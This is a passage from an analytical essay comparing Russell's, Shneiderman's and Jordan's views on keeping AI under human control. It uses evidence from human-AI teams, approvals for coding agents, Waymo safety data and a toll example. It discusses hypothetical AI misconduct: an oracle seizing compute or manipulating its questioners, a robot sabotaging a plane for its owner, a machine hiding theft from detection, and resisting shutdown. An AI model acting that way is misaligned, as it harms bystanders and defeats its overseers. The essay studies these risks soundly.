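| – people better than the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first row means that an average combination of people and AI did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. The second row means that it did better than only about 41 per cent of scores from the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. So the AI usually helped the people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

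The last two rows are the most informative. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with a study that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's advice.

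Both tasks left room for improvement. If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right about 88 per cent of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95 per cent on the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). Participants came close to that limit with the birds because they could often tell when the AI was wrong. They couldn't do this with the reviews, so many of their corrections made the results worse. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a veto is valuable only if the person tends to use it when the machine is wrong.

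People may accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, which is called automation bias, or ignore good advice because they dislike the machine. Across these experiments, neither the AI's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference, though both might be expected to help people avoid these mistakes. This is a difficulty for Shneiderman's approach, which relies heavily on informative displays to make human control work.

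The meta-analysis is less damaging to Shneiderman's main proposal. In more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. But in his favourite examples, such as the phone camera, the person and the machine do different parts of the job, and neither reviews everything the other does. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large gain or a moderate loss.

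Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a person who makes the average result slightly worse may still be worth including if that person prevents a few disastrous errors. But someone would have to check that the person does prevent them, and if Bainbridge is right, human monitors may be most likely to miss rare errors.

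All the experiments predate the current generation of AI. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and if the pattern holds, giving a person the final decision will reduce accuracy on more of them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews research on collaboration and describes the same split, with losses on judgement tasks and gains in creating content and formulating problems. Tong also warns that people who rely on AI gradually lose their skills. The review synthesises existing work, so it is weak evidence that the pattern holds for newer models.

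People still help where they know something the machine doesn't. In the freelance programming tests by Li and colleagues, the simulated client greatly improved the results by answering questions at the start, without checking any code. This supports giving people control over goals and settings more than giving them a veto over each step.

### How people supervise programming agents

Programming agents offer good evidence of whether people use moment-by-moment control when they have it. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads files, writes code and runs commands, and can ask the user for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

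That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the user refuses 30. A careful user might refuse all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. A user who refused 30 at random would stop 0.3 dangerous requests on average. Both would approve 97 per cent of requests. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which requests were dangerous.

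Interviews suggest that users may become inattentive. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) worried about permissions at first but paid less attention once the requests became familiar. Another said that following the agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leaves this for future experiments to test.

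Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which replaces manual review of each action, the default on several plans. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. If the safety result holds generally, asking a person to approve every action adds work without adding protection. But Anthropic sells the product, the customers who chose auto mode may have differed from the rest, and more code changes do not necessarily mean better ones.

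Users had already been moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted more often during complex tasks.

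These figures may reflect users learning when the agent needs help, or giving it harder work. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. We also can't tell from the figures whether an interruption prevented a mistake or caused one.

*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study by ai-agent-economy, reports that Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, twice as often as people interrupted it. This is closer to Russell's design than to Shneiderman's, since the machine decides when to consult the person. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and in experiments with REVOIR, ordinary models were poor at judging when to ask.

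Developers often prefer to set controls in advance. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* specified directories that the agent could not touch and commands it could not run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight starts as early as configuration and planning. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve of the 21 worried about losing their understanding of the code, an instance of the fading expertise that Bainbridge described.

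A sensible arrangement would let harmless actions proceed, require approval for risky ones and forbid a few altogether. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this, along with checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example reached the user, including all the dangerous ones, the user would have time to read each of them. This works only if the rules sort requests correctly, because the user will never see a dangerous action misclassified as harmless. These studies record what developers do and want, but have not yet tested whether control over settings leads to fewer accidents.

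### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless cars are the hardest case for Shneiderman because they have removed the driver from a life-critical task that he wanted people to keep directing. In his 2020 paper, he charted cars from 1980 as having modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 as having high automation but "inadequate human control". He thought reliable, safe and trustworthy self-driving cars with high levels of both could arrive by 2040. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he cited fatal accidents involving self-driving cars as evidence that it is dangerous to start a design with machine autonomy.

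By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. For crashes causing a serious injury or a death, it calculates about 3 instead of 58.

A company's analysis of its own safety needs an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method and covered an earlier period. Driverless-car companies then had to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read descriptions of the incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to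 the police. They counted 64 such incidents for Waymo's driverless cars, including the doubtful ones.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

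The rates differ because the two analyses count crashes differently. For instance, Waymo raises the rate for human drivers to allow for injuries that nobody reported to the police. The reductions still agree closely, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. Both analyses take the number of driverless miles from Waymo, which is the main weakness they share.

Part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt, since the Waymo car was empty in about half of the 64 crashes. But the cars also had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, including those without injuries, and ran into the back of another car 91 per cent less often.

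These results are strong evidence against the idea that a car needs a person at the controls to be safer than ordinary driving on city streets. They don't show that removing the driver is safer than Shneiderman's alternative, an attentive driver with automatic braking, collision avoidance and similar aids, because they compare driverless cars with drivers in general, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. To test his design, researchers would need crash rates for drivers with the latest aids on the same streets. Those rates would have to include drivers who stop paying attention because of the aids, since a design that works only for people who stay alert would have Bainbridge's problem.

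Waymo hasn't removed people completely, either. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that remote staff can help when a car runs into difficulty. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told her that it "is not autonomous driving" but highly automated driving with many people behind the scenes. This gives some support to Shneiderman, who expected regional control centres to take over much of the driver's role. But his forecast still looks wrong about how driving would develop. He doubted in 2020 that passengers would be able to sit back and read within a decade, and six years later Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

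### The freeway ban

Neither safety analysis covers freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and had extended the service to five of its 13 operating areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said there had been no injuries or collisions.

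In 2020 Shneiderman listed construction zones and guidance from police among the special cases that make full autonomy difficult, and in 2022 he wrote that the presence of emergency vehicles "requires full human control", because drivers may have to follow hand signals or spoken commands. The incidents support his predictions on these cases, though nobody has published how often human drivers enter closed lanes, for comparison. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human decisions help most where the person is still better than the machine. The specialists must also do the kind of monitoring Bainbridge described, watching a car that seldom needs their intervention.

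The ban is an example of institutional oversight, which has a clear advantage over a driver because nobody has to react within seconds. Regulators could look at a pattern of incidents and remove the cars from one type of road while leaving them on streets where their record is good. But this oversight isn't a complete success. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections by Waymo, which gradually brought back freeway rides from late July, and the cars then entered construction zones again. It is also impossible to say how many injuries the ban has prevented, since the November incidents caused none.

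Human control can mean control by institutions rather than by the person using the machine. A review of Shneiderman's book in The New Atlantis objects that his plan for cars makes the driver secondary to regional operators, emergency services and the police. Shneiderman suggests, for example, that police, fire and ambulance crews could have equipment to control nearby cars, much as firefighters have keys that override lifts. Such equipment might have let the Highway Patrol stop the Waymo that tried to get past, but it would not give the person in the car any more control.

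Regulators also need better information. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records, but these described only 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out some of the descriptions entirely. They warn that researchers can't keep reading every report as fleets grow. They could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the study, but without mileage data the researchers could not tell whether its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers.

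## Where do the two critiques disagree?

Russell, Shneiderman and Jordan could each find a different fault in the same music recommender. Russell would object that its fixed objective, such as clicks, rewards it for making listeners' tastes more predictable. Shneiderman worries about people who manipulate recommenders to spread hatred or change election results, and he thinks better user controls would limit the damage. Jordan complains that online music has no economic mechanism that rewards musicians properly.

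A company could correct any one of these faults without correcting the other two. It could learn exactly what each listener loves and still pay musicians almost nothing, or give listeners excellent controls and still maximise clicks within the settings they chose.

Russell criticises the fixed objective, Shneiderman the assumed trade-off between automation and human control, and Jordan the idea that intelligence belongs to a single mind. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, Jordan describes the usual result as a central organisation that provides services to passive users and "reaps the rewards". These criticisms are compatible, but the critics' remedies can conflict when a machine has to decide what to do for somebody.

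### A hundred drivers and two roads

One of Jordan's examples is an app that recommends routes to the airport. Suppose 100 drivers set off at about the same time. A fast road takes 20 minutes with up to 50 cars on it and 40 minutes with more, and a slow road always takes 30. Thirty of the drivers will miss their flights if the journey takes more than 25 minutes, and missing a flight is as bad for each of them as 300 extra minutes of driving.

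Suppose an app has the fixed objective of finding each driver's quickest route. It checks two roads before anyone has left and sends all 100 drivers down the faster one. The traffic makes every trip take 40 minutes, and the 30 drivers with planes to catch miss them. A better objective, minimising total driving time, would send 50 drivers down each road. But the app still wouldn't know who has a plane to catch, so if it assigned roads at random, about 15 people would miss their flights.

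An assistance agent working for all 100 drivers would ask who has a plane to catch. If everyone answers truthfully, it gives the 30 travellers the fast road, fills the other 20 places at random, and nobody misses a plane. But a driver with time to spare does better by lying. An honest one has a 50 in 70 chance of getting the slow road, so claiming to have a plane to catch saves about 7 minutes on average. If everyone makes that claim, the agent learns nothing and has to choose at random again.

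A designer who followed Shneiderman might show drivers both roads and the number of places left on the fast one, then let them choose. The first 50 to choose it would get the fast road. Each driver would control their own route, but how long their journey takes would still depend on the other 99 drivers.

Jordan would consider a market. Suppose everyone values a minute at 50 cents. The fast road is then worth $5 to a driver with no plane to catch and $155 to one who would otherwise miss a flight. If the toll is $5, all the drivers who would otherwise miss a flight pay it. The other drivers don't mind which road they take, and 20 of them fill the remaining places. Nobody has to explain why they are in a hurry, and nobody gains by lying.

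The toll works less well if some people are poor. If 10 of the travellers have only $4 to spend, they miss their planes, although they need the fast road as much as the other 20 do. Unequal wealth makes willingness to pay a poor measure of how much somebody wants something, as Fickinger, Critch, Russell and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a paper about machines that serve several people. Here the operator could solve the problem by sharing out the $250 of toll revenue in advance. Each driver would get $2.50, and the 10 could then afford the toll.

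| Design | Average journey | Planes missed, out of 30 | Total cost, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest route for each driver | 40 minutes | 30 | 13,000 |
| Lowest total driving time | 25 minutes | about 15 | 7,000 |
| Assistance agent, honest drivers | 25 minutes | 0 | 2,500 |
| Assistance agent, everyone claims to have a plane | 25 minutes | about 15 | 7,000 |
| Drivers choose, first come first served | 25 minutes | about 15 | 7,000 |
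| $5 toll | 25 minutes | 0 | 2,500 |
| $5 toll, ten travellers can't afford it | 25 minutes | 10 | 5,500 |

The example suits a market because drivers want something scarce that an operator can easily charge for. If there were only one driver and the roads were empty, the toll would be pointless, and an assistance agent that asked about the plane would do just as well.

### Who takes the initiative?

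Shneiderman wants the person to start and direct the machine's work. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) considers several proposals of this general kind and finds none sufficient.

One proposal is to have people and machines work in teams. Russell grants that a cynic might call this a public relations ploy to disguise job losses, but he thinks it helps a little and that such teams are desirable. A team fails if its members have different objectives, though, so designers would still have to give the machine the right one. Shneiderman rejects the idea of machines as teammates because a machine can't share responsibility for the result.

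Another proposal is to leave goals out of the machine. Russell answers that a machine without goals would have no reason to prefer one action to another, or a human paradise to a planet covered in paperclips. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence can do without objectives, but Shneiderman and Jordan don't think that. For example, a camera's autofocus has the objective of a sharp picture, and the photographer decides what to point it at.

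Russell takes a third proposal, Oracle AI, more seriously. An oracle only answers questions, such as whether an infection causes Alzheimer's, perhaps with just yes or no. It can read the world's information but can't change anything directly. Russell warns that an oracle rewarded for quick, accurate answers would have reason to seize more computing power, or to influence its questioners to ask easier questions. Designers could require it to prove that each answer followed from its information, but they would still have to control the process that decided which calculations to do.

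Despite these problems, Russell would choose an oracle if superintelligent AI were close. At a workshop in 2018, his research centre asked people what they would do if they knew it was less than a decade away. Russell said he would persuade developers to put off building a general-purpose agent and build an oracle instead, because an oracle is "almost certainly easier" to control and would still be worth trillions of dollars. So he accepts the main safety argument for tools, but he also thinks that people would lose a great deal by giving up robots and assistants.

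Unlike oracles, most of Shneiderman's tools act on the world. A dishwasher washes dishes, but only after somebody starts it. An assistance agent could start by itself if it expected the owner to approve, which helps when the owner doesn't know something needs doing. A tool can provide some of the same benefit by alerting its user. For example, a navigation app can warn of an accident ahead and leave the driver to choose another road.

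Russell and Shneiderman both worry about people becoming helpless. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people have almost nothing useful to do. He calls such a future a disaster. His machine would recognize that people want to keep their abilities and would sometimes hold back, which requires it to judge when help does harm. Shneiderman would instead have designers leave activities like playing the piano to people from the start. Russell also admits that effort is tiring, so people might choose machines that help slightly too much.

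### Do people have to say what they want?

Jordan has called it "absurd" for computers to work out users' preferences. The toll example supports his view well. Whether somebody would pay $5 to save ten minutes depends on their flight, how long the security queue usually is, and what else they could do with the money. A computer could watch them for a year and still guess wrong, but they can decide quickly once they see the price, and some people may have no preference until then.

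However, the machine in an assistance game can use people's choices, commands, requests, permissions and bids as evidence of their preferences. For example, a driver who pays the toll shows that the ten minutes are worth at least $5 to them. Jordan's criticism would be fair if Russell proposed a machine that only watched people, but he doesn't.

Russell also argues against relying on what people say. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that people can't necessarily articulate their values and needs, so designers should build machines that respond to those values anyway. A driver who asks a navigation app for the fastest route doesn't tell it to avoid flooded underpasses, and nobody could design a control panel with a switch for every such case. The app needs a default, which has to come from an engineer's rule or from evidence about what people generally want.

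Russell thinks there is plenty of evidence of what people want. Most books, films and broadcasts show people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Even ancient records of copper traded for barley show something about what people valued. A machine could form a general picture from these sources and then revise it for each person.

Interpreting the evidence is harder. Russell points out that small actions belong to larger plans. Someone typing a word may be writing the introduction to an essay, perhaps as part of an attempt to change a whole field. The machine has to know all these levels to understand what the typing is for. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) observes that Russell's approach depends on machines understanding what people truly prefer, which people have long been trying to work out for themselves.

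Machines must also observe people to infer their preferences. Russell expects billions of machines to do this through cameras, keyboards and touch screens and to share what they learn, subject to privacy constraints. Shneiderman, in the Issues in Science and Technology essay, warns about "surveillance capitalism", in which companies secretly collect private data and use it for targeted advertising. The route app could search a driver's email for a plane ticket, but the driver might much prefer to be asked. An assistance agent could learn to respect that preference, but perhaps only after reading the email.

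Asking people or offering them a price seems better for choices they know they are making, while inference is more useful for things they wouldn't think to mention. A route app needs both because it has to know about the flight and the underpass.

### One person or many?

Russell wants machines to predict each person's preferences separately, with billions of models if necessary. Critics often suppose that he wants to give machines one set of human values, but he told Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single universal set to put in. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but could still cook it for neighbours who borrowed it for a weekend. This approach accounts for differences between people, but doesn't settle what a machine should do when they want incompatible things.

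Russell concludes that the simplest answer, making each machine loyal to its owner, can't work unless the machine also takes other people's preferences into account. He imagines a woman, Harriet, who has arranged to meet the secretary-general on the night of her anniversary dinner. Her robot, Robbie, solves the problem by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. In the road example, 100 loyal assistants would all claim that their drivers had planes to catch.

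A machine could instead try to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Russell draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes, among other things, that if everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, a machine acting for them should be too. Under these assumptions, the machine must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi argued that an impartial machine should give everyone the same weight.

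Russell notes that the theorem also assumes that people share beliefs about the world. If they don't, the weights given to their preferences have to change as events show who was right. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure of rain and wants to see a film, while Bob puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent and wants to go to the beach. If they start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's preferences should count 4.5 times as much as Bob's (0.9 divided by 0.2). Though this sounds unfair, both would happily agree in advance to see a film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way.

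Adding up utilities also requires a common scale. Alice might behave the same way whether a pinprick and a lollipop were worth −1 and +1 to her or −1,000 and +1,000. Some economists have concluded that comparing utilities between people is meaningless. Russell is less pessimistic, and suggests that machines could start with a broad range of possible scales and use evidence such as how much waiting time somebody would accept. The problem is absent from the table of designs for the two roads only because a minute is assumed to be worth the same to everyone.

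A perfectly impartial machine might be useless to its owner. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. Russell suggests that robots may need some loyalty to their owners, and that society might have to compensate owners when it wants their robots to help others. Compensation would bring prices back into a design meant to rely on preferences.

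### Why people might mislead a shared machine

In an assistance game with one person and one machine, both players have the same goal, so the person has no reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when the machine serves several people, because the machine aims for the best total result across the group while each person wants the best result for themselves. They apply Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting. It implies that people can gain by misrepresenting what they want under any method of combining their preferences, unless the method gives one person the final choice or allows only two outcomes.

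In a small simulated world, the researchers found that a person could quickly calculate the most useful way to mislead a robot that learned from several demonstrations. The basic method was to exaggerate. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016 that learned from Twitter conversations. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments.

Their remedy is to learn from choices that have consequences for the person making them. For instance, the route agent might look at who skipped breakfast to leave early. Drivers will not skip breakfast to pretend they are in a hurry if breakfast is worth more to them than the 7 minutes they could gain.

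Fickinger and colleagues prove that a person always does best by choosing honestly if these consequences matter enough. Suppose the reward for a single choice is a whole number from 0 to 10. A dishonest choice lowers the person's direct reward by at least 1, and the machine's response can gain them at most 10. If the person cares more than ten times as much about the direct result of their own choice as about what the machine does next, they can't gain by lying. Consequences that matter less still reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when the direct result counts as much as the outcome of the vote.

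The full guarantee applies best to machines that do a small part of the work. A very capable machine would do most of it, so people would gain more by influencing the machine and lose less by acting dishonestly. This is a problem for Russell, whose design is supposed to work for very capable machines.

Jordan's work, such as the contract for drug trials, starts from this conflict of interest. He wants designers to take people's goals as given, "understood and respected, not designed". Russell could agree with that, but he has less confidence in markets. He writes that leaving the market to sort out AI systems is unlikely to work, partly because they affect people outside the transaction. The toll, for instance, doesn't compensate anyone who lives beside the fast road. Russell calls for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, comparable to city planning, which sounds a lot like Jordan's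 programme.

The 2026 paper that Russell and Jordan co-authored (Ananthakrishnan et al.) doesn't settle this disagreement, because it still models one person and one assistant with a shared objective.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the app infers that a driver would pay a $30 toll and pays it, and the driver objects. The records show only the app's estimate of what the driver wanted. If the driver had pressed a button marked "$30", the records would show the driver's decision. Shneiderman's designs make it easier to determine who was responsible, because the person makes more of the choices explicitly. But if the company designed the button badly, its records could make the driver look responsible for the company's mistake.

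Russell considers making the owner or manufacturer strictly liable, as dog owners in most US states are for bites. He objects that a loyal machine would avoid getting caught. Suppose it can steal $100 for its owner, and the fine is $1,000. The theft doesn't pay if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. If the machine can reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the expected fine is $10 and the theft is worthwhile.

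Shneiderman's flight recorders and independent investigators would raise the chance of detecting harmful behavior by a machine, if the machine couldn't alter the records. Russell would rather remove the motive for such behavior by making the machine care about the people it might harm. The two measures support each other, since investigators need records to check whether a machine has the preferences its designers intended.

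Jordan also expects outside checks. He predicts that markets for AI will create work for auditors and insurers, both of which are on Shneiderman's list of independent overseers, and that regulators will have convenient places to intervene. He adds that a company has less reason to supply a biased model if it knows customers will test its predictions against their own measurements. An ordinary assistance game leaves this problem out because it assumes the machine has no interests of its own, even though a company with its own interests may have built it.

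### How capable is the machine?

The critics also have different machines in mind. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell assumes a machine that exceeds human abilities and has already thought of any plan to switch it off. He compares relying on an off switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, a champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares. Shneiderman's examples are mostly cameras, lifts and medical pumps, which can't plan against their users.

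This helps explain why they disagree about what is urgent. Russell argues that work on controlling superintelligent AI should start well before it arrives, just as nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on stopping an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. In his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman describes harms that people can prevent without a theory of superintelligence. He lists some that had already happened by 2021, such as stock market crashes and fatal accidents, and warns of biased decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole.

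Which design works better depends on how capable the machine is. A weak machine may infer people's wishes badly, so an assistance agent built on it gains little from its uncertainty and could annoy its user with pointless questions. A simple control works well on such a machine. As machines improve, their inferences should get better, but people find it harder to notice a mistake in time or stop a machine that has reason to resist. Engineers would therefore have to know roughly how capable a system was before choosing a design.

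### Can each approach absorb the other?

Russell can easily fit Shneiderman's controls into an assistance game by treating each use of a control as evidence of what the person wants. But then a control no longer has a guaranteed effect. A car that treated pressing the brake pedal this way might infer that the driver had pressed it by mistake, and fail to brake.

Shneiderman could use an assistance agent inside a tool. The route app could display "You seem to have a plane to catch" and let the driver correct it before choosing a road. This keeps much of the benefit of inference and lets the driver see what the app has inferred. It loses its value when decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to check, as with an airbag or a programming agent that needs permission hundreds of times.

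In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) propose another combination. Several people share control of a system, and the method combines learning what they want with maximising their total welfare. This resembles Shneiderman's idea of keeping people in control, but here the machine balances their interests.

Jordan could add assistance agents to a market. Each driver's agent would learn how much the driver values a faster journey, then bid for a place on the road. The driver wouldn't have to think about tolls, and the market would stop the agents from all choosing the same road. But each agent would serve its own driver, so poor travellers and people living beside the road would have the same problems as before.

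Russell could include the bids in a game with many people, but the players would no longer share a reward, which is what makes the game with one person manageable. He would also need rules that give people a reason to be honest, and Jordan wants AI researchers to learn how to design such rules from economists. The case for combining the two approaches is therefore stronger than it looks from their arguments about whether to build agents.

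The two critiques still disagree about what a machine should do when it is confident that a person's instruction is a mistake. Russell's principles don't require the machine to obey, so it should sometimes override the person. Shneiderman would usually let the person decide, except where engineers have installed a lock in advance.

In the earlier off-switch example, the person errs 2 per cent of the time, and the machine is 99 per cent sure that an action worth +10 or −10 is good. If that confidence is justified, obeying the person yields 9.7 on average and overriding them yields 9.8, so a control that always works loses 0.1. If the machine should have been only 90 per cent sure, obeying yields 8.8 and overriding yields 8, so the control gains 0.8. The control is therefore the better choice if the chance that the machine is overconfident in this way is more than about 11 per cent. An overconfident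 machine is likely to misjudge that chance, which is a reason for engineers to decide in advance which controls it must always obey.

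## Can AI remain a tool when autonomy pays?

Engineers can decide in advance which controls a machine must always obey, but their employer has to sell the machine. If customers prefer one that works without stopping to ask them, a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. This is a problem for both Russell and Shneiderman, because asking a person takes time whether the machine decides when to ask, as in Russell's approach, or its designer does, as in Shneiderman's.

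### Why agents might displace tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work the way Google Maps does. Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool calculates which action would score highest and shows somebody the result, while an agent also takes the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could leave the action to people.

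The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would beat tools in the market and would also be more intelligent. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a program does a job and a person then needs an hour to check it:

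| Program's time | Total with checking | Total without checking | Speed-up from removing the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |

The person checking does the same work in every row, but a firm gains more by removing the checker as the program improves. The firm would still keep the checker if the mistakes they caught would have cost more than the delay.

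Branwen illustrates the whole process with "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

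Branwen's other argument is that a program learns better when it can choose actions. A network learning to tell cats from dogs gains little from 99 dog photos and one cat photo, and would learn more if it could select more cat photos. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions not found in those games. Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

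This argument covers actions as different as a network choosing which part of a picture to examine and a robot choosing where to move its arm. But a company can let a program choose its own training photos without letting it spend money or send emails. Better learning is therefore a good reason to automate decisions inside the laboratory, but a weaker reason to let the finished product act freely. Language models also learned a great deal from predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world.

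The economic argument has better evidence. YouTube's recommender used to predict the next video a viewer would watch, until the company switched to reinforcement learning, which accounts for how a recommendation affects what the viewer does later. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because it could "lead the users toward a different state". Russell objects to social media algorithms because they steer users in this way, but the switch was a commercial success.

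*Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, it might recommend that they let it act, because the tool itself may be the most useful resource they have.

Branwen grants that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or stop it in places, but expects the competitive pressure to adopt them to continue. The argument doesn't establish how much other forces can limit adoption.

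### Why companies replace workers

If a machine needs a supervisor, the employer saves only part of a wage. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) explains why researchers, businesses and governments all favour replacing workers over helping them do more.

Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the tasks are possible and useful. Managers find it easiest to automate one task at a time because they can leave the rest of the business unchanged and measure the saving. Governments add to the incentive to automate by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

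Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $52,000 a year. An 8 per cent payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $54,000, so the firm buys the machine when it would otherwise have hired the worker.

Brynjolfsson thinks replacement also creates less value in the long run. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed, people would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and cart repairs, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. However, the firm that replaces a worker keeps the saving, while the worker's family and town bear much of the loss. The trap in his title is that workers who are no longer needed also lose their power to bargain for a share of the gains, and those who control the technology may have no reason to give them one.

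He wouldn't slow the technology down. He would tax labour and capital more equally, or even tax wages less than capital, and pay for training that firms neglect because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. It also asks why critics blame the Turing test rather than an economic system that concentrates the gains. The distinction is unclear even in Brynjolfsson's own example. He counts Amazon as augmentation because it reinvented the bookshop, but a cashier whose shop closed might call it replacement. He concedes in a note that the distinction can be hard to apply, so he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies. The argument about taxes doesn't depend on classifying each product.

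A machine can also replace workers without being autonomous. A dishwasher replaces labour, but somebody has to start it. Replacing workers requires autonomy when their work consists of deciding what to do next, as a manager's or a programmer's does.

### Selling services instead of a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that competition does not require general agents. Customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and they don't care whether one machine could do both. If developers automate the work of building AI systems, they can produce a specialised system for each new task. A single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals would then add risk without adding anything customers want to buy.

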